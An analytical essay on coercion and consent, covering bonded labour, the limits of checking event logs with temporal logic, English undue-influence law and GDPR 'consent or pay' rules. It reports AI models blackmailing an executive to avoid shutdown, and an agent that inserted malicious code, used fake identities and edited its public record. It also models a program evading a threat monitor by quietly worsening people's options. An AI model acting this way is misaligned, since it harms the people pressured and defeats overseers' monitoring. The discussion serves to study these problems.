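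Suppose a villager who doesn't repay the bank gains 5 immediately. Suppose also that their future is worth 20 with bank loans, 17 as a bonded labourer and 10 with no credit.

| | Repays the bank | Does not repay | Will the bank lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonded labour banned | 20 | 5 + 10 = 15 | Yes |
| Bonded labour allowed | 20 | 5 + 17 = 22 | No |

When bonded labour is available, the bank expects villagers not to repay and refuses to lend. The villagers then choose bonded labour because it gives them 17 instead of 10, although they would have had 20 if it were banned. Each villager makes the best choice available, and the landlord may have done nothing to the bank except offer villagers an alternative to it.

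Genicot accepts that a ban can do harm. If the bank would not lend either way, a ban would reduce the villager's 17 to 10. This could explain why many freed labourers went back to their masters where governments did not strictly enforce bans. For a ban to help, banks must also offer better terms than landlords, which is likely if banks compete and landlords have a local monopoly. The economist T. N. Srinivasan had found that a ban makes bonded labourers worse off, but he assumed that a landlord would turn away anyone who had failed to repay a bank. Genicot sees no reason for a landlord to do so, since such a person could still be a profitable worker.

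Landlords can also take a more active part. CMI's *Is bonded labour voluntary?* defines a bonded labourer as someone who is trapped by a landlord's use of power and would never have entered the relationship if given the choice. On this definition, Genicot's villagers are not bonded labourers unless "the choice" includes the bank loans they never got.

### Which of these agreements are coerced?

The accounts of coercion give the same result for the employer with guns, but they differ on most other points. In the table, the planter is someone who helped keep people off the land and then offered them work, but did not threaten to evict them.

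| Case | Statistical baseline | Moral baseline | Situation if the proposer did not exist | Zimmerman | Complaint Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer with guns | Threat, unless violence is routine | Threat | Threat | Coerces | Invalid |
| Planter | Offer | Threat, if workers had a right to use the land | Offer, if other planters would have kept the land closed | Coerces | Does not apply |
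| Landlord and merchant | Threat, unless people already expect it | Threat, if he may not use his custom this way | Threat | Coerces | Invalid, if the labourer has a legitimate complaint |
| Landlord offering bonded labour | Offer | Offer, unless he owes better terms | Threat, if the bank would have lent | Coerces only if being an alternative counts as preventing loans | Does not apply |
| Developer | Not a threat | Not a threat | Not a threat | Seems to coerce | Does not apply |

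Basu's landlord is difficult for moralised accounts because he resembles Uncool in *Boycott*, who threatened only to take his business elsewhere. One difference is that Uncool withholds his own money, while the landlord uses his money to make somebody else withhold goods. Suppose Uncool had told the club's only drinks supplier to stop deliveries or lose his business. The owner would seem to have a stronger complaint, but someone could still reply that Uncool may buy from whomever he likes. Wertheimer and Dougherty could not judge the case without a view about how people may use their economic power. Basu's comparison with separate islands does not require an answer to this question, and it captures what is disturbing about the landlord. He makes the threat himself and has an outsider carry it out, whereas in the usual cases of third-party coercion the outsider makes the threat.

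The planter case shows a gap in Dougherty's Complaint Principle, which covers penalties that depend on whether a person refuses. People in Barbados lost access to land whether or not they took a job. Zimmerman's condition about preventing a better alternative fits this case well. He requires the alternative to be feasible, and St Vincent is good evidence that it was.

Garnett's account of subjection faces a different problem in the planters' case. According to Dippel and colleagues, a single planter was rarely the only employer available. If workers could choose between several acceptable jobs, they were not subject to any one planter's will, even though the planters together had left them little choice but plantation work. By contrast, a villager who depends on a single landlord for credit is subject to that landlord's will, even if the landlord never interfered with the bank.

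The landlord's proposal of bonded labour looks like a threat if we compare it with what would have happened without him, because the villager would then have had a bank loan. Calling it a threat seems too harsh, since a new shop can also drive out an older one that some customers preferred, and its owner does not threaten them by opening. Genicot's argument better supports considering a government ban on bonded labour than calling a particular villager's consent invalid.

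The developer makes the neighbours much worse off than they would have been without her, but she doesn't penalise them for refusing, since they will lose the green either way. On Zimmerman's conditions, however, she seems to coerce each of them. Once she has secured the other two votes, a neighbour is slightly better off taking the cent but would be far better off keeping the green, which the developer is actively preventing. This is hard to accept, because any neighbour could vote no and give up only one cent. It would be more accurate to say that each neighbour freely agreed to vote yes, but none of them agreed to lose the green.

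## What a record of events can show about coercion

An employer who buys guns to frighten workers doesn't shoot the ones who accept the job. Their records would show an offer, an acceptance and a wage, just as they would if the employer had no guns. The guns might appear elsewhere in the accounts, but a landlord's reputation for spite that pressures tenants to agree would not. This makes it hard to check agreements by applying a rule to the record, which is an obvious way to check a computer program that seeks agreement from thousands of people.

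### Consent as a recorded act

Computer scientists have often treated consent as something a program can log. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, traces this habit to a privacy doctrine from the 1960s called "notice and choice". Under this doctrine, a company tells people what it will do with their information and asks them to agree, and a click on "I accept" counts as consent. Singh objects that people accept whatever terms they see, because the terms are complicated and the company won't negotiate.

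Singh lists nine criteria for consent. One is visibility, which means that consent must be communicated in a way others can observe. Two others are that nobody coerces the person and that the recipient does not subjugate them. A log can show that someone said yes, and perhaps that they were old enough, but it provides much less evidence of whether they were paying attention, believed the right things or felt free to refuse. Singh also asks whether it is right to rely on consent from someone who is desperate, but leaves that question for future research.

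*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) gives a formula for decisions that affect several people. Each person counts as 1 if they consent and 0 if they don't, weighted by how much they have at stake. A group has authorised a decision if the consenting share of the total stake reaches some threshold, which the axiom sets at 100 per cent. Suppose a tenant has a stake of 9 in a new lease and the landlord a stake of 1. If both say yes, the share is 100 per cent, so the lease passes even the strictest version of the test, and it would still pass if the landlord had been ready to ruin the tenant for saying no.

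Farzulla accepts that the 1 can stand for a verified act of authorisation but does not show whether the person was enthusiastic, reluctant or choosing between unacceptable options. Farzulla therefore recommends auditing the options separately. Someone who picks the less harmful of two imposed options may authorise that choice without authorising whoever removed the others, which is close to Enoch's idea that people consent to one thing rather than another. The paper does not give a complete account of coercion, so the auditor would still need one.

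### Traces and trace predicates

Even a better test of the log couldn't show whether the consent was valid. To see why, we need to be more exact about what a log contains.

A trace is the recorded sequence of states and events in one run of a system. At each step, it lists which of a fixed set of statements are true. The trace of a simple sale might be "proposal", then "yes", then "payment". Logicians usually treat traces as infinite, so the trace of a finished sale continues with empty steps.

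A trace predicate is a pass-or-fail test whose result depends only on the single trace being tested. It can be treated as the set of traces that pass. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) uses this definition and defines a system as satisfying the test if every trace the system can produce is in the set.

Programmers often write such tests in linear temporal logic, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds a few words about time to ordinary logic, such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The rule "no transfer before consent" becomes:

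(not transfer) W consent

The W stands for "weak until". The rule requires that no transfer happens until there is consent, or ever if there is no consent. So:

- a trace with consent at step 2 and a transfer at step 3 passes;
- a trace with a transfer at step 2 and consent at step 3 fails;
- a trace with neither passes.

The last trace would fail under the ordinary "until" because that operator also requires consent to arrive eventually, which is an unreasonable requirement for people who just want to be left alone.

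The rule has a loophole, since a single consent permits every later transfer. We can close it by adding that after each transfer, no other may occur until there is a new consent. A computer can check rules like these automatically and detect, for example, that a company charged a customer's card before the customer agreed to anything.

### Two landlords with the same record

Imagine two landlords who each ask a tenant to pay $500 towards a new roof. If the tenant refused, the easygoing landlord would drop the subject, while the vindictive one would wrongfully evict the tenant. The vindictive landlord hasn't said so, but everyone in the building knows it.

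| | Tenant agrees | Tenant refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Easygoing landlord | Proposal, yes, payment | Proposal, no, nothing further |
| Vindictive landlord | Proposal, yes, payment | Proposal, no, eviction |

Both tenants agree. The easygoing landlord's tenant would like a better roof, and the vindictive landlord's tenant is afraid of losing their home. We can now prove that no trace predicate gives the right verdict on both agreements:

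1. Both agreements produce the same trace, namely proposal, yes, payment.
2. A trace predicate's verdict depends only on the trace.
3. So every trace predicate gives both agreements the same verdict.
4. The easygoing landlord's tenant gave valid consent and the vindictive landlord's tenant did not.
5. So every trace predicate is wrong about at least one of them.

The proof applies to any method that has only these three events to go on, including a logic more powerful than linear temporal logic, a very large neural network or an experienced judge. If one in ten such traces comes from a vindictive landlord, a test that passes them all will be wrong about a tenth of them, and no other test that uses only the trace has a lower expected error rate.

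Records of events are especially misleading about the most effective threats, because nobody carries out a threat that has worked. Suppose one landlord frightens 99 of 100 tenants into paying, and a less frightening landlord gets 80 of 100 to pay. If both evict everyone who refuses, the records show one eviction under the first landlord and 20 under the second. An inspector who judged the landlords by their evictions would investigate the less frightening one.

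### Recording threats

One could object that the traces left out something important. If the vindictive landlord had said "Pay or I'll evict you", the log could have recorded a "threat", and a rule could reject any trace in which a threat comes before a yes. The landlords would then produce different traces, so the proof would no longer apply.

A record of events works well for showing explicit threats. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, AI models acting as email assistants in a fictional company blackmailed an executive who was planning to shut them down. They wrote the threats in messages, where any reader could see them.

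A record of events doesn't help with unspoken threats. Menace, in Dougherty's *Reputation* case, and Basu's landlord don't need to say anything, because people already know how these two treat anyone who refuses.

What a record shows also depends on who keeps it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several AI models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes go in, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

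The fake identities were closer to deception than to a threat, but they show how two records of the same events can differ. AISI's log showed that one agent ran all the accounts, but on the project's public pages they could have passed for separate people who wanted the change. The agent could also alter part of that public record. AISI discovered all this only because its security team noticed unusual network traffic, not because a test had flagged the pressure on the maintainer.

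Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. The conditions were unusual, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. It is also unclear what the model thought it was doing. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So even a complete record of a model's reasoning may be a poor guide to why it acted.

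It is also hard to decide which sentences to log as threats, because the wording alone isn't enough to tell. Whoever adds the label has to know what would otherwise have happened, or what the speaker owed the listener. If they label the sentences correctly, the rule works because they have already made the difficult judgment about which ones are threats.

### Going further back

Another response is to start the record earlier. In Zimmerman's example, an employer kidnaps a worker, strands them on an island and then offers them a job. The employer looks helpful if the record begins with the offer, but starting it a day earlier would include the kidnapping. A rule could treat consent as invalid whenever the record shows that one party worsened the other's alternatives and later got their agreement. This rule would also cover a planter who helped to close off public land before offering work.

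It is hard to say how far back the record should start, and an earlier start might not help someone born into slavery, or the customers of the daughter who inherited all the wells. The rule would also apply to people who have done nothing wrong. For example, a landlord may lawfully raise everyone's rent in January and ask one tenant to help pay for a roof in June. The rent rise left the tenant worse off, but it might be unrelated to the roof.

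The proof also applies to longer records. Suppose both landlords have the same ten-year history before the proposal, and no tenant refused them anything in that time. Their records are still identical, but they still differ in what they would do after a refusal.

An earlier refusal would be evidence, because we could see what happened next. But the more pressure people are under, the fewer refusals there are to learn from. In the Los Angeles police figures, only three drivers refused a search. Even if nothing bad happened to any of them, that would be compatible, by the usual 95 per cent standard, with police retaliating against as many as 63 per cent of drivers who refuse. The three may also have had the least to fear, in which case we could learn even less from their experience about other drivers.

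### Comparing several runs

Computer security researchers have a similar problem. Suppose a program copies a secret number into a public message. In one run, the secret is 7 and the message contains 7. This run alone doesn't prove that the program leaks the secret, because a program that always prints 7 would produce the same result. We have to compare it with a run in which the secret is different.

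Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, call such a requirement a hyperproperty. A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of traces a system can produce, whereas a trace predicate is a condition on one trace. They introduced HyperLTL, which extends linear temporal logic so that a rule can refer to several runs at once. For example, a rule can require any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs, whatever the secrets are.

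If we can see everything the two landlords might do, we can distinguish them with an ordinary trace predicate, "no eviction after a refusal", and don't need HyperLTL. The vindictive landlord's system fails it because one of its possible runs contains a refusal followed by an eviction. We couldn't distinguish them before because we had only the run in which the tenant agreed.

Even an inspector who sees every possible run of events may have to compare the runs. Suppose a person deals with a surgeon, a shopkeeper or a robber, and the log records only what the person answers, whether they pay and whether they live.

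| | Person agrees | Person refuses | No proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Pays and lives | Dies | Dies |
| Shopkeeper | Pays and lives | Lives | Lives |
| Robber | Pays and lives | Dies | Lives |

Every run in the robber's row also appears in the surgeon's or the shopkeeper's row. So a trace predicate, which judges each run separately, must accept all of the robber's runs if it accepts all of theirs. The robber's row differs only in its combination of runs, since refusing him is fatal but never meeting him is not.

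HyperLTL can express this as a rule that, for any two runs that begin in the same way, one in which the person refuses a proposal and one in which they never receive it, the person must do equally well in both. The surgeon's and shopkeeper's proposals satisfy this rule, but the robber's violates it. In the notation used for threats and offers, the rule requires r = b, where r is how well the person does by refusing and b is how well they would have done without the proposal. The rule resembles noninterference, a security requirement that ordinary users see the same things they would see if users with secret access had done nothing.

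The rule needs a safeguard against systems that don't allow refusals. If an app has a "yes" button but no "no" button, it has no runs in which anyone refuses, so it passes the rule automatically. HyperLTL can refer only to runs the system can produce. Chalupa and colleagues extend an existing logic so that a rule can also refer to runs the system cannot produce. One of their examples requires a system to respond to every possible input, including inputs it doesn't currently accept. In the same way, we could require that for every answer a person might give, the system has a run in which they give it.

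### "If the tenant had refused"

To judge a particular tenant's consent, we need to be able to say of a single trace, and not just of the whole system, that the landlord would have evicted the tenant if the tenant had refused. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) adds such statements to temporal logic. It builds on the philosopher David Lewis's theory, which says roughly that "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the possible worlds most like ours where A happens. In the paper's version, the possible worlds are traces.

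Finkbeiner and Siber give the example of a lift that goes back and forth between the bottom and middle floors of a three-storey building. If the lift had gone up twice in a row, it would have reached the top. It might have been there two steps after the start, but it would not necessarily have been, because it could have made the two moves later. Lewis's original definitions get both claims about timing wrong if neither the earlier nor the later moves count as closer to what really happened. Finkbeiner and Siber therefore define a stricter "would" and a looser "might".

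This distinction is useful for threats that may not be carried out. Suppose the vindictive landlord evicts tenants who refuse immediately but forgets about the roof within a week, so tenants who refuse later keep their homes. If refusing immediately and refusing later are equally close to what happened, it is false that a tenant who refused would have lost their home, but true that they might have. Wertheimer's example of a revolver with one bullet raises the same issue, and someone writing a rule would have to decide whether "might" is enough.

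These formulas are consistent with the proof about the landlords, even though they apply to single traces. A formula about what would have happened is definitely true or false only once someone has specified which traces count as possible and which are closest to the actual one. For example, suppose the actual trace is "proposal, yes, payment". The formula "if the tenant had refused, the landlord would have evicted them" is false of this trace if the possible traces are those of the easygoing landlord, but true if they are those of the vindictive landlord. The logic helps us draw conclusions from this extra information, but the information has to come from somewhere other than the trace.

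Someone may be able to work out everything a computer program might do from its code. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a computer can decide whether such a formula holds of a trace that ends in a repeating loop, provided that suitable formulas describe the possible traces and how similar they are. The computation can grow enormously, though, and Clarkson and colleagues described their algorithm for checking HyperLTL as impractical for real-world programs. A landlord poses a larger problem, because nobody has a list of everything he might do.

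### Adding what people are entitled to

Even with a complete list, comparing runs shows only whether refusing makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. That doesn't settle whether their consent is valid. The rule that passed the surgeon also passes Nozick's slave owner, who would have beaten the slave anyway. It fails Uncool in *Boycott*, because refusing him costs the club owner money.

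Deciding what would happen without the proposal can require a value judgement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses attempts to measure how a recommender system, such as the program that chooses posts for a social media feed, has changed its users. One method compares users with how they would have been without the system, but that could mean with random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's system or no platform at all. Each alternative gives a different baseline, and Carroll and colleagues think the choice between them can hide political disagreements about which changes are harmful.

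We could instead add labels for what each person is entitled to. The log would record that the slave has a right not to be beaten, and that the club has a right not to have Uncool spread lies about it but no right to his business. A better rule would be that refusing must never deprive someone of anything the other party owes them. This rule puts the moral baseline in a form that a computer can check. The slave owner breaks it, and so does Uncool in *Slander*, but not in *Boycott*.

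A test for valid consent has to use both what people are owed and what would follow a refusal. We need to know what the club is owed to tell *Boycott* from *Slander*. But both landlords' tenants are entitled to stay in their homes, so adding that label to both traces leaves them identical. We can tell the landlords apart only if we also know what would follow a refusal.

There is also no formula for assigning the labels. To a computer, "entitled" is another statement that is true or false at each step. Whether the test clears a passer-by who charges a drowning swimmer $10,000 depends on whether the programmer has written that the passer-by has a duty to help. Dougherty could not explain cases like the blackmailed politician's. A programmer could still add the right label to such cases by hand, but would have no general rule for the next one.

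One could also label the trace "valid" or "invalid" directly. The test result would then always match the label, but only because someone had already decided whether the consent was valid.

### Rewarding agreement and penalising flagged traces

So far the landlords have behaved the same way whether or not anyone was checking, but a test can become less reliable once someone has a reason to pass it. Suppose a program recruits tenants for a drug trial and earns a reward worth $1,000 for each agreement, minus its costs. As before, a tenant would normally want $800 to spend two weeks in the clinic. A monitor fines the program for every trace that contains a threat.

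| What the program does | Reward with no fine | Reward with a $500 fine | Effect on the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $800 | $200 | $200 | $0 |
| Pays $200 and threatens to make refusing $600 worse | $800 | $300 | −$600 |
| Spends $100 to make the tenant's outside option $600 worse, then pays $200 | $700 | $700 | −$600 |

With no fine for threats, the program does best by making them. Once the fine is more than $100, it does best by worsening the outside option without saying anything. Raising the fine to a million dollars makes no difference, because the program has already stopped making threats. The monitor's figures would show that threats had disappeared, but each tenant would still be $600 worse off.

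The program would go back to paying the full $800 only if every unflagged way of worsening the tenants' outside option by $600 cost more than the $600 it saved. The fine doesn't make any of those ways more expensive. It could encourage the program to improve its offer instead, for example by letting tenants choose their own dates so that they want less money. But neither approach produces a flagged trace, so the fine doesn't favor one over the other. If worsening the outside option is cheaper, the program has more reason to do that.

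The program could do all of this without intending to coerce anyone. Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training, and an intent if it reasons or plans about how the behaviour affects some objective. A program that learns by trial and error could vary many aspects of how it deals with tenants and keep whatever is followed by more agreements. It might end up making the tenants' alternatives worse without representing their fear, or even the fact that they have alternatives.

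On Nozick's conditions, a program that isn't trying to make refusing worse would not be coercing anyone, though the tenants might reasonably not care whether it was trying. Dougherty's view seems better suited to cases like this because it doesn't require any attempt to manipulate. But his Complaint Principle would not cover a program that worsened every tenant's position in advance, just as it did not cover the planters.

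Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may fail to act on its incentives because it has too little data, training or ability. It also needs the power to affect people's lives, and a program that can only send messages can't change anyone's rent. If worsening someone's alternatives takes months, a program that learns only from today's answers has little chance of discovering that this works. Learning from results over a year would improve that chance.

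Carroll and colleagues mention search engines as programs that largely determine what their users can choose from. If a user depends on the results, a search engine could exert coercive power by hiding some of them to serve its own objectives. The record of a purchase would then show that the user picked the best option on the page. They also note that researchers have paid less attention to coercion by algorithms than to manipulation.

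The AISI case offers limited support for this model. AISI says that nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and that the deception was a by-product of trying to complete a difficult task. That fits the idea that a system can pressure people merely because pressure is useful. But AISI was not rewarding the agent for agreements or fining it for recorded threats, so the case doesn't show that a fine would push an AI model towards less visible kinds of pressure.

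### Hard bargaining

A rule that flags threats in the record will also flag many people who are bargaining fairly. "If you won't lower the price, I'll buy from someone else" has the same form as a threat, and so does a union's notice that its members will strike. The rule would flag a coach who will drop any player for refusing a steroids test, although the players' consent is valid. It would also flag a doctor who tells a patient, "If you refuse this operation, you will die", unless it distinguished warnings from threats.

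These mistakes could easily outnumber the correct results. Imagine 1,000 negotiations, of which 20 involve coercion, ten of them with an explicit "or else", and one in ten of the other 980 contains a legitimate "or else". A rule that flags every "or else" would flag 108 negotiations, 98 of them legitimate, and miss ten of the 20 coercive ones. A narrower rule, such as one that flags only threats of violence, would also miss Uncool's threat to spread false rumours.

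A rule that is too broad could also leave people less informed. If a landlord really will have to sell the building unless the tenants help pay for the roof, the tenants need to know this before they decide. A program that loses reward for every "or else" statement could learn not to tell them. The tenants might then refuse to pay and find out only afterwards that they were going to lose their homes.

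## Tests that look beyond the record

An English father who was short of money got his children to pledge part of their future inheritance to pay his mortgage debts. When *Bainbrigge v. Browne* came to court in 1881, the judge had no direct evidence that the father had pressured them, so a test limited to the record would have upheld the agreement. But the children were still partly under his control, none of them seemed to know much about business, and he didn't come to court to explain himself. From this, the judge inferred undue influence, and the children won.

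### Trust and a transaction that needs explaining

The modern English rules come from the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), a judgment on eight appeals by what was then the country's highest court. In each case, a wife had used her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or those of his business. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, explained that people who claim undue influence must normally prove it. But they can do so without showing what the other person said or did if they prove that:

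1. they placed trust and confidence in the other person, or the other person had gained ascendancy over them;
2. the transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship don't readily account for it.

The other person then has to produce evidence that they did not abuse their influence. If they can't, the court infers that they did. The worse the transaction was for the person who agreed to it, the better the explanation has to be.

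For some relationships, such as parent and child, solicitor and client, or doctor and patient, the law presumes that one person had influence over the other and allows no evidence to the contrary. Courts infer that the influence was misused only if the transaction also calls for an explanation. Otherwise, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, they would have to suspect every birthday present from a child to a parent. Marriage is not one of these relationships, and Lord Nicholls thought that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not ordinarily need explaining, because she often has her own interest in keeping the business going.

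The presumption is good for detecting pressure that works through trust or dependence, where nobody needs to make a threat. It is less useful against strangers. Eugenia Demotsis's loan called for an explanation, but nothing suggests that she relied on Batsakis to look after her interests, though Lord Nicholls left some room for cases in which someone exploits a vulnerable person. A vindictive landlord who asks for $500 towards a roof might also escape the presumption, because the payment looks ordinary.

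People who did nothing wrong can also lose under this presumption. Suppose a woman freely gives most of her savings to her doctor, who has become her closest friend, and dies without telling anyone why. The doctor may have no way to rebut the presumption. Shifting the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence can't establish what happened, and it seems fair that this should usually be the person who had the influence and gained from the transaction.

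### What a lawyer's advice can cure

Independent advice can help to rebut the presumption, but a person may fully understand a large gift and still make it under someone else's influence. The House of Lords therefore treated it as a question of fact whether advice had freed the person from that influence.

Most of the appeals involved a third party, because the husbands had allegedly applied the pressure but the banks had received the guarantees. Dougherty and Enoch disagree about whether consent is valid when the recipient doesn't know about the pressure. English law makes the answer depend on what the bank did. A bank that knows a wife is guaranteeing her husband's debts must take certain precautions, and if it doesn't, she can cancel the guarantee if he used undue influence. It has to:

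- write to her directly and ask her to choose a solicitor;
- send the solicitor the relevant facts about her husband's finances;
- wait for written confirmation that the solicitor has explained the risks to her.

The solicitor has to meet the wife without her husband, explain that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, and tell her that the decision is hers alone. The same solicitor may also act for her husband, because Lord Nicholls thought that requiring a separate solicitor would cost too much. The solicitor does not have to establish that she is free of undue influence or stop her from making an unwise decision, and should refuse to act only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her.

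Advice can help a wife understand the guarantee, and a private meeting gives her a chance to say no. But neither changes what her husband will do if she refuses, so if he has threatened to throw her out, she still faces that threat. Lord Bingham expected the precautions to virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife, but only to reduce the risk that he had coerced her.

*Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) concerned when banks must take these precautions. A bank lent £384,000 to Catherine Waller-Edwards and her partner, understanding that £39,500 of it would pay off his car loan and credit card. A judge found that he had unduly influenced her, but three courts in turn held that the bank had no reason to inquire because the loan as a whole looked like joint borrowing. The UK Supreme Court reversed this, holding that a lender must take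 the full precautions whenever it can see that more than a trivial part of a couple's non-commercial loan will pay one borrower's debts.

Like a rule for checking a log, this rule depends only on the face of the transaction. But a flagged loan leads to a meeting with a solicitor, not a finding that the consent is invalid. Wrongly flagging a loan therefore does little harm, which makes a crude rule much easier to defend. The rule will still miss cases where a woman's partner bullies her into a loan that appears to be for both of them.

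### Refusing without detriment

European data protection law pays more attention to what happens after a refusal. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent to the use of personal data must be "freely given", and an organisation that relies on consent has to be able to show that it was. The main criteria are whether:

- people can refuse or withdraw consent without detriment;
- there is a clear imbalance of power;
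- people have to consent to unnecessary uses of their data to get a service;
- people can agree to some uses and refuse others.

An organisation can fail all of these without threatening anyone. If there is a clear imbalance of power, as there often is with an employer or a public authority, the organisation can rely on consent only in exceptional circumstances and must prove that refusing has no adverse consequences.

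The hardest recent cases involve "consent or pay", where a website lets people in only if they accept tracking for personalised advertising or pay a fee. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union said that users who refuse tracking must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The European Data Protection Board, which promotes consistent application of the GDPR, then considered what this means for large platforms. Its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024) concludes that in most cases these platforms cannot obtain valid consent if the only alternative is to pay. It advises them to consider adding a free version with less intrusive advertising, such as adverts on topics the user has chosen.

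Suppose that using a social network is worth 10 to someone, tracking is worth −3, adverts without tracking −1 and the subscription fee −6.

| What the user does | Value to the user |
|---|---|
| Accepts tracking | 7 |
| Pays the fee | 4 |
| Leaves the network | 0 |
| Uses a free version without tracking, if there is one | 9 |

When a service offers no free version without tracking, the user accepts tracking. This shows only that they dislike tracking less than paying or leaving, and they would refuse it if they had that free option.

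The EDPB is especially concerned about platforms that built a large following before asking anyone to pay. Someone who leaves such a platform may lose years of contacts, and a parent may stop hearing about activities for their children. This concern is close to the statistical baseline, because long-standing users expected to keep using the service for free. A new platform with the same terms would take nothing away from them.

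Alliance Digitale's *Position paper on the EDPB's ongoing work on 'Consent or Pay' Models* (2024) objects that the opinion neglects the freedom to conduct a business, and that many online services may be unable to afford a free version without personalised adverts. The objection has some force, because a customer who won't pay for bread goes without it, and we don't usually think this detriment makes other customers' consent invalid.

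In an opinion that covers only large platforms, the EDPB holds that personal data is not a tradeable commodity and that people should not have to pay to enjoy a fundamental right. But it accepts that platforms have no general duty to offer a free service. If users have no right to a free service, it isn't obvious that charging them penalises them for refusing to be tracked. The argument that it does is most convincing for platforms that people can't realistically leave, and regulators would wrongly condemn many small websites if they applied it as strictly to them.

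Being able to refuse without detriment also doesn't help people who click "accept" out of habit. The GDPR's separate requirements for clear information and an unambiguous choice partly address this.

### Meta's consent screens

Meta began using consent or pay in November 2023. In April 2025, the European Commission found that this breached the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest platforms, and fined Meta €200 million, according to Digital Policy Alert. The finding covers only March to November 2024. Meta then introduced a free version with less personalised adverts, which the Commission assessed separately (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025).

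A free version helps little if people don't notice it. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, complains that Meta put the new option late in the sequence of screens, described it in unclear and non-neutral language, and made the later steps look unimportant. The Commission said in its published decision that Meta might still be breaking the law. In *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*, Barczentewicz criticises the Commission's stated willingness to disregard the economic cost to the companies it regulates.

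In October 2025, the Commission and the EDPB published draft guidelines on how the two laws fit together. According to Digital Watch's *Public consultation*, the guidelines raise doubts about "pay or accept" models and restrict repeated requests for consent. In December, the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced that from January 2026, Meta would let users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised adverts and sharing less for more limited personalisation. The Commission said it would then collect evidence on how many people chose each option and what effect the change had.

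None of this settles whether consent given on the 2026 screens is valid. In June 2026, the EDPB's *Consent* page still listed the 2024 opinion. The figures the Commission asked for will need careful interpretation, since high acceptance can result from real indifference to tracking or from a badly designed screen. Comparing acceptance before and after Meta made the options equally easy to find would be more informative.

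### Trying out a refusal

Courts and regulators usually examine consent after someone has complained. Singh points out that an artificial agent also has to judge consent in advance, when it decides whether to ask for consent and whether to act on it. Unlike a court, people who build or inspect such an agent can often rerun it. If a tenant said yes to a recruiting program, inspectors can restore the program to the moment before the answer, change the answer to no and see what the program does.

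Inspectors can also send in volunteers who refuse. If 300 randomly chosen refusals lead to no retaliation, they can be 95 per cent confident that the program retaliates after less than about 1 per cent of refusals. Three refusals, as in the Los Angeles police figures, would be much weaker evidence.

This would expose a program that behaves like the vindictive landlord, even if it never makes a threat. The inspectors would have to follow the volunteers long enough to notice slower repairs or a higher rent. They would also have to check what the program told other people, because Basu's landlord does his damage through the merchant.

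Testing how a program responds to refusals would not reveal whether it had made everyone's alternatives worse before asking for anything. It would also miss a tenant's unfounded fear of eviction, which invalidates consent under Dougherty's Subjective Principle. A capable program might also suspect that it was being tested, as Mythos 5 often did in simulation, and treat refusals better than it otherwise would.

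Inspectors would condemn some honest programs if they counted every loss that follows a refusal, such as a patient's death from an untreated illness or a club's loss of a customer like Uncool.

### What a person can still do

We can ask what kinds of life a person could still lead after refusing, rather than how much they would lose. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) do this using Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which measures how well off people are by what they are actually able to do and be.

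One test uses Q for the set of lives open to a person and v for how well each life goes by that person's own values. Because v has several dimensions, a gain in one doesn't automatically make up for a loss in another. A life is maximal if no other available life is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Under the test, an interaction that changes Q to Q′ is permissible only if, for every maximal life in Q, Q′ contains a life at least as good in every respect.

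For example, suppose a tenant can live near her mother, which scores 8 for family and 3 for work, or move to the city, which scores 3 for family and 8 for work. Both lives are maximal. A letting program then gets her blacklisted in the city but finds her a better job near her mother, which raises that life's work score to 5. The program fails the condition because no life still open to her scores at least 8 for work. It would fail even if she had been planning to stay near her mother.

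The condition applies to the Caribbean planters, who kept freed people off the land. It fails to cover the lecherous millionaire, because he only adds an option. It also seems to apply to Uncool if his boycott would close a club that the owner has built a life around.

London and Heidari define coercion more narrowly, as using force, or threatening to leave someone with a set of options they regard as worse in some respect, without an independent right to do so. Under this definition Uncool is not coercion, but the reference to rights makes the account moralised. Their examples include ransomware and firms that, as job advertisements move online, could demand private information from anyone who wants to see vacancies. They do not intend their model for automatic checks and expect serious ethical and technical difficulties in using it that way.

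### Removing the reason to worsen alternatives

The recruiting program in the earlier example did best by quietly making a tenant's outside option worse. In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a way to train programs so that they have no incentive to do this. The designers first choose a part of the world that the program should not use as a means, such as what a tenant gets by refusing. They then reward the program only for effects that don't pass through that part. The researchers call this a path-specific objective because it counts some causal paths from an action to the reward and ignores others.

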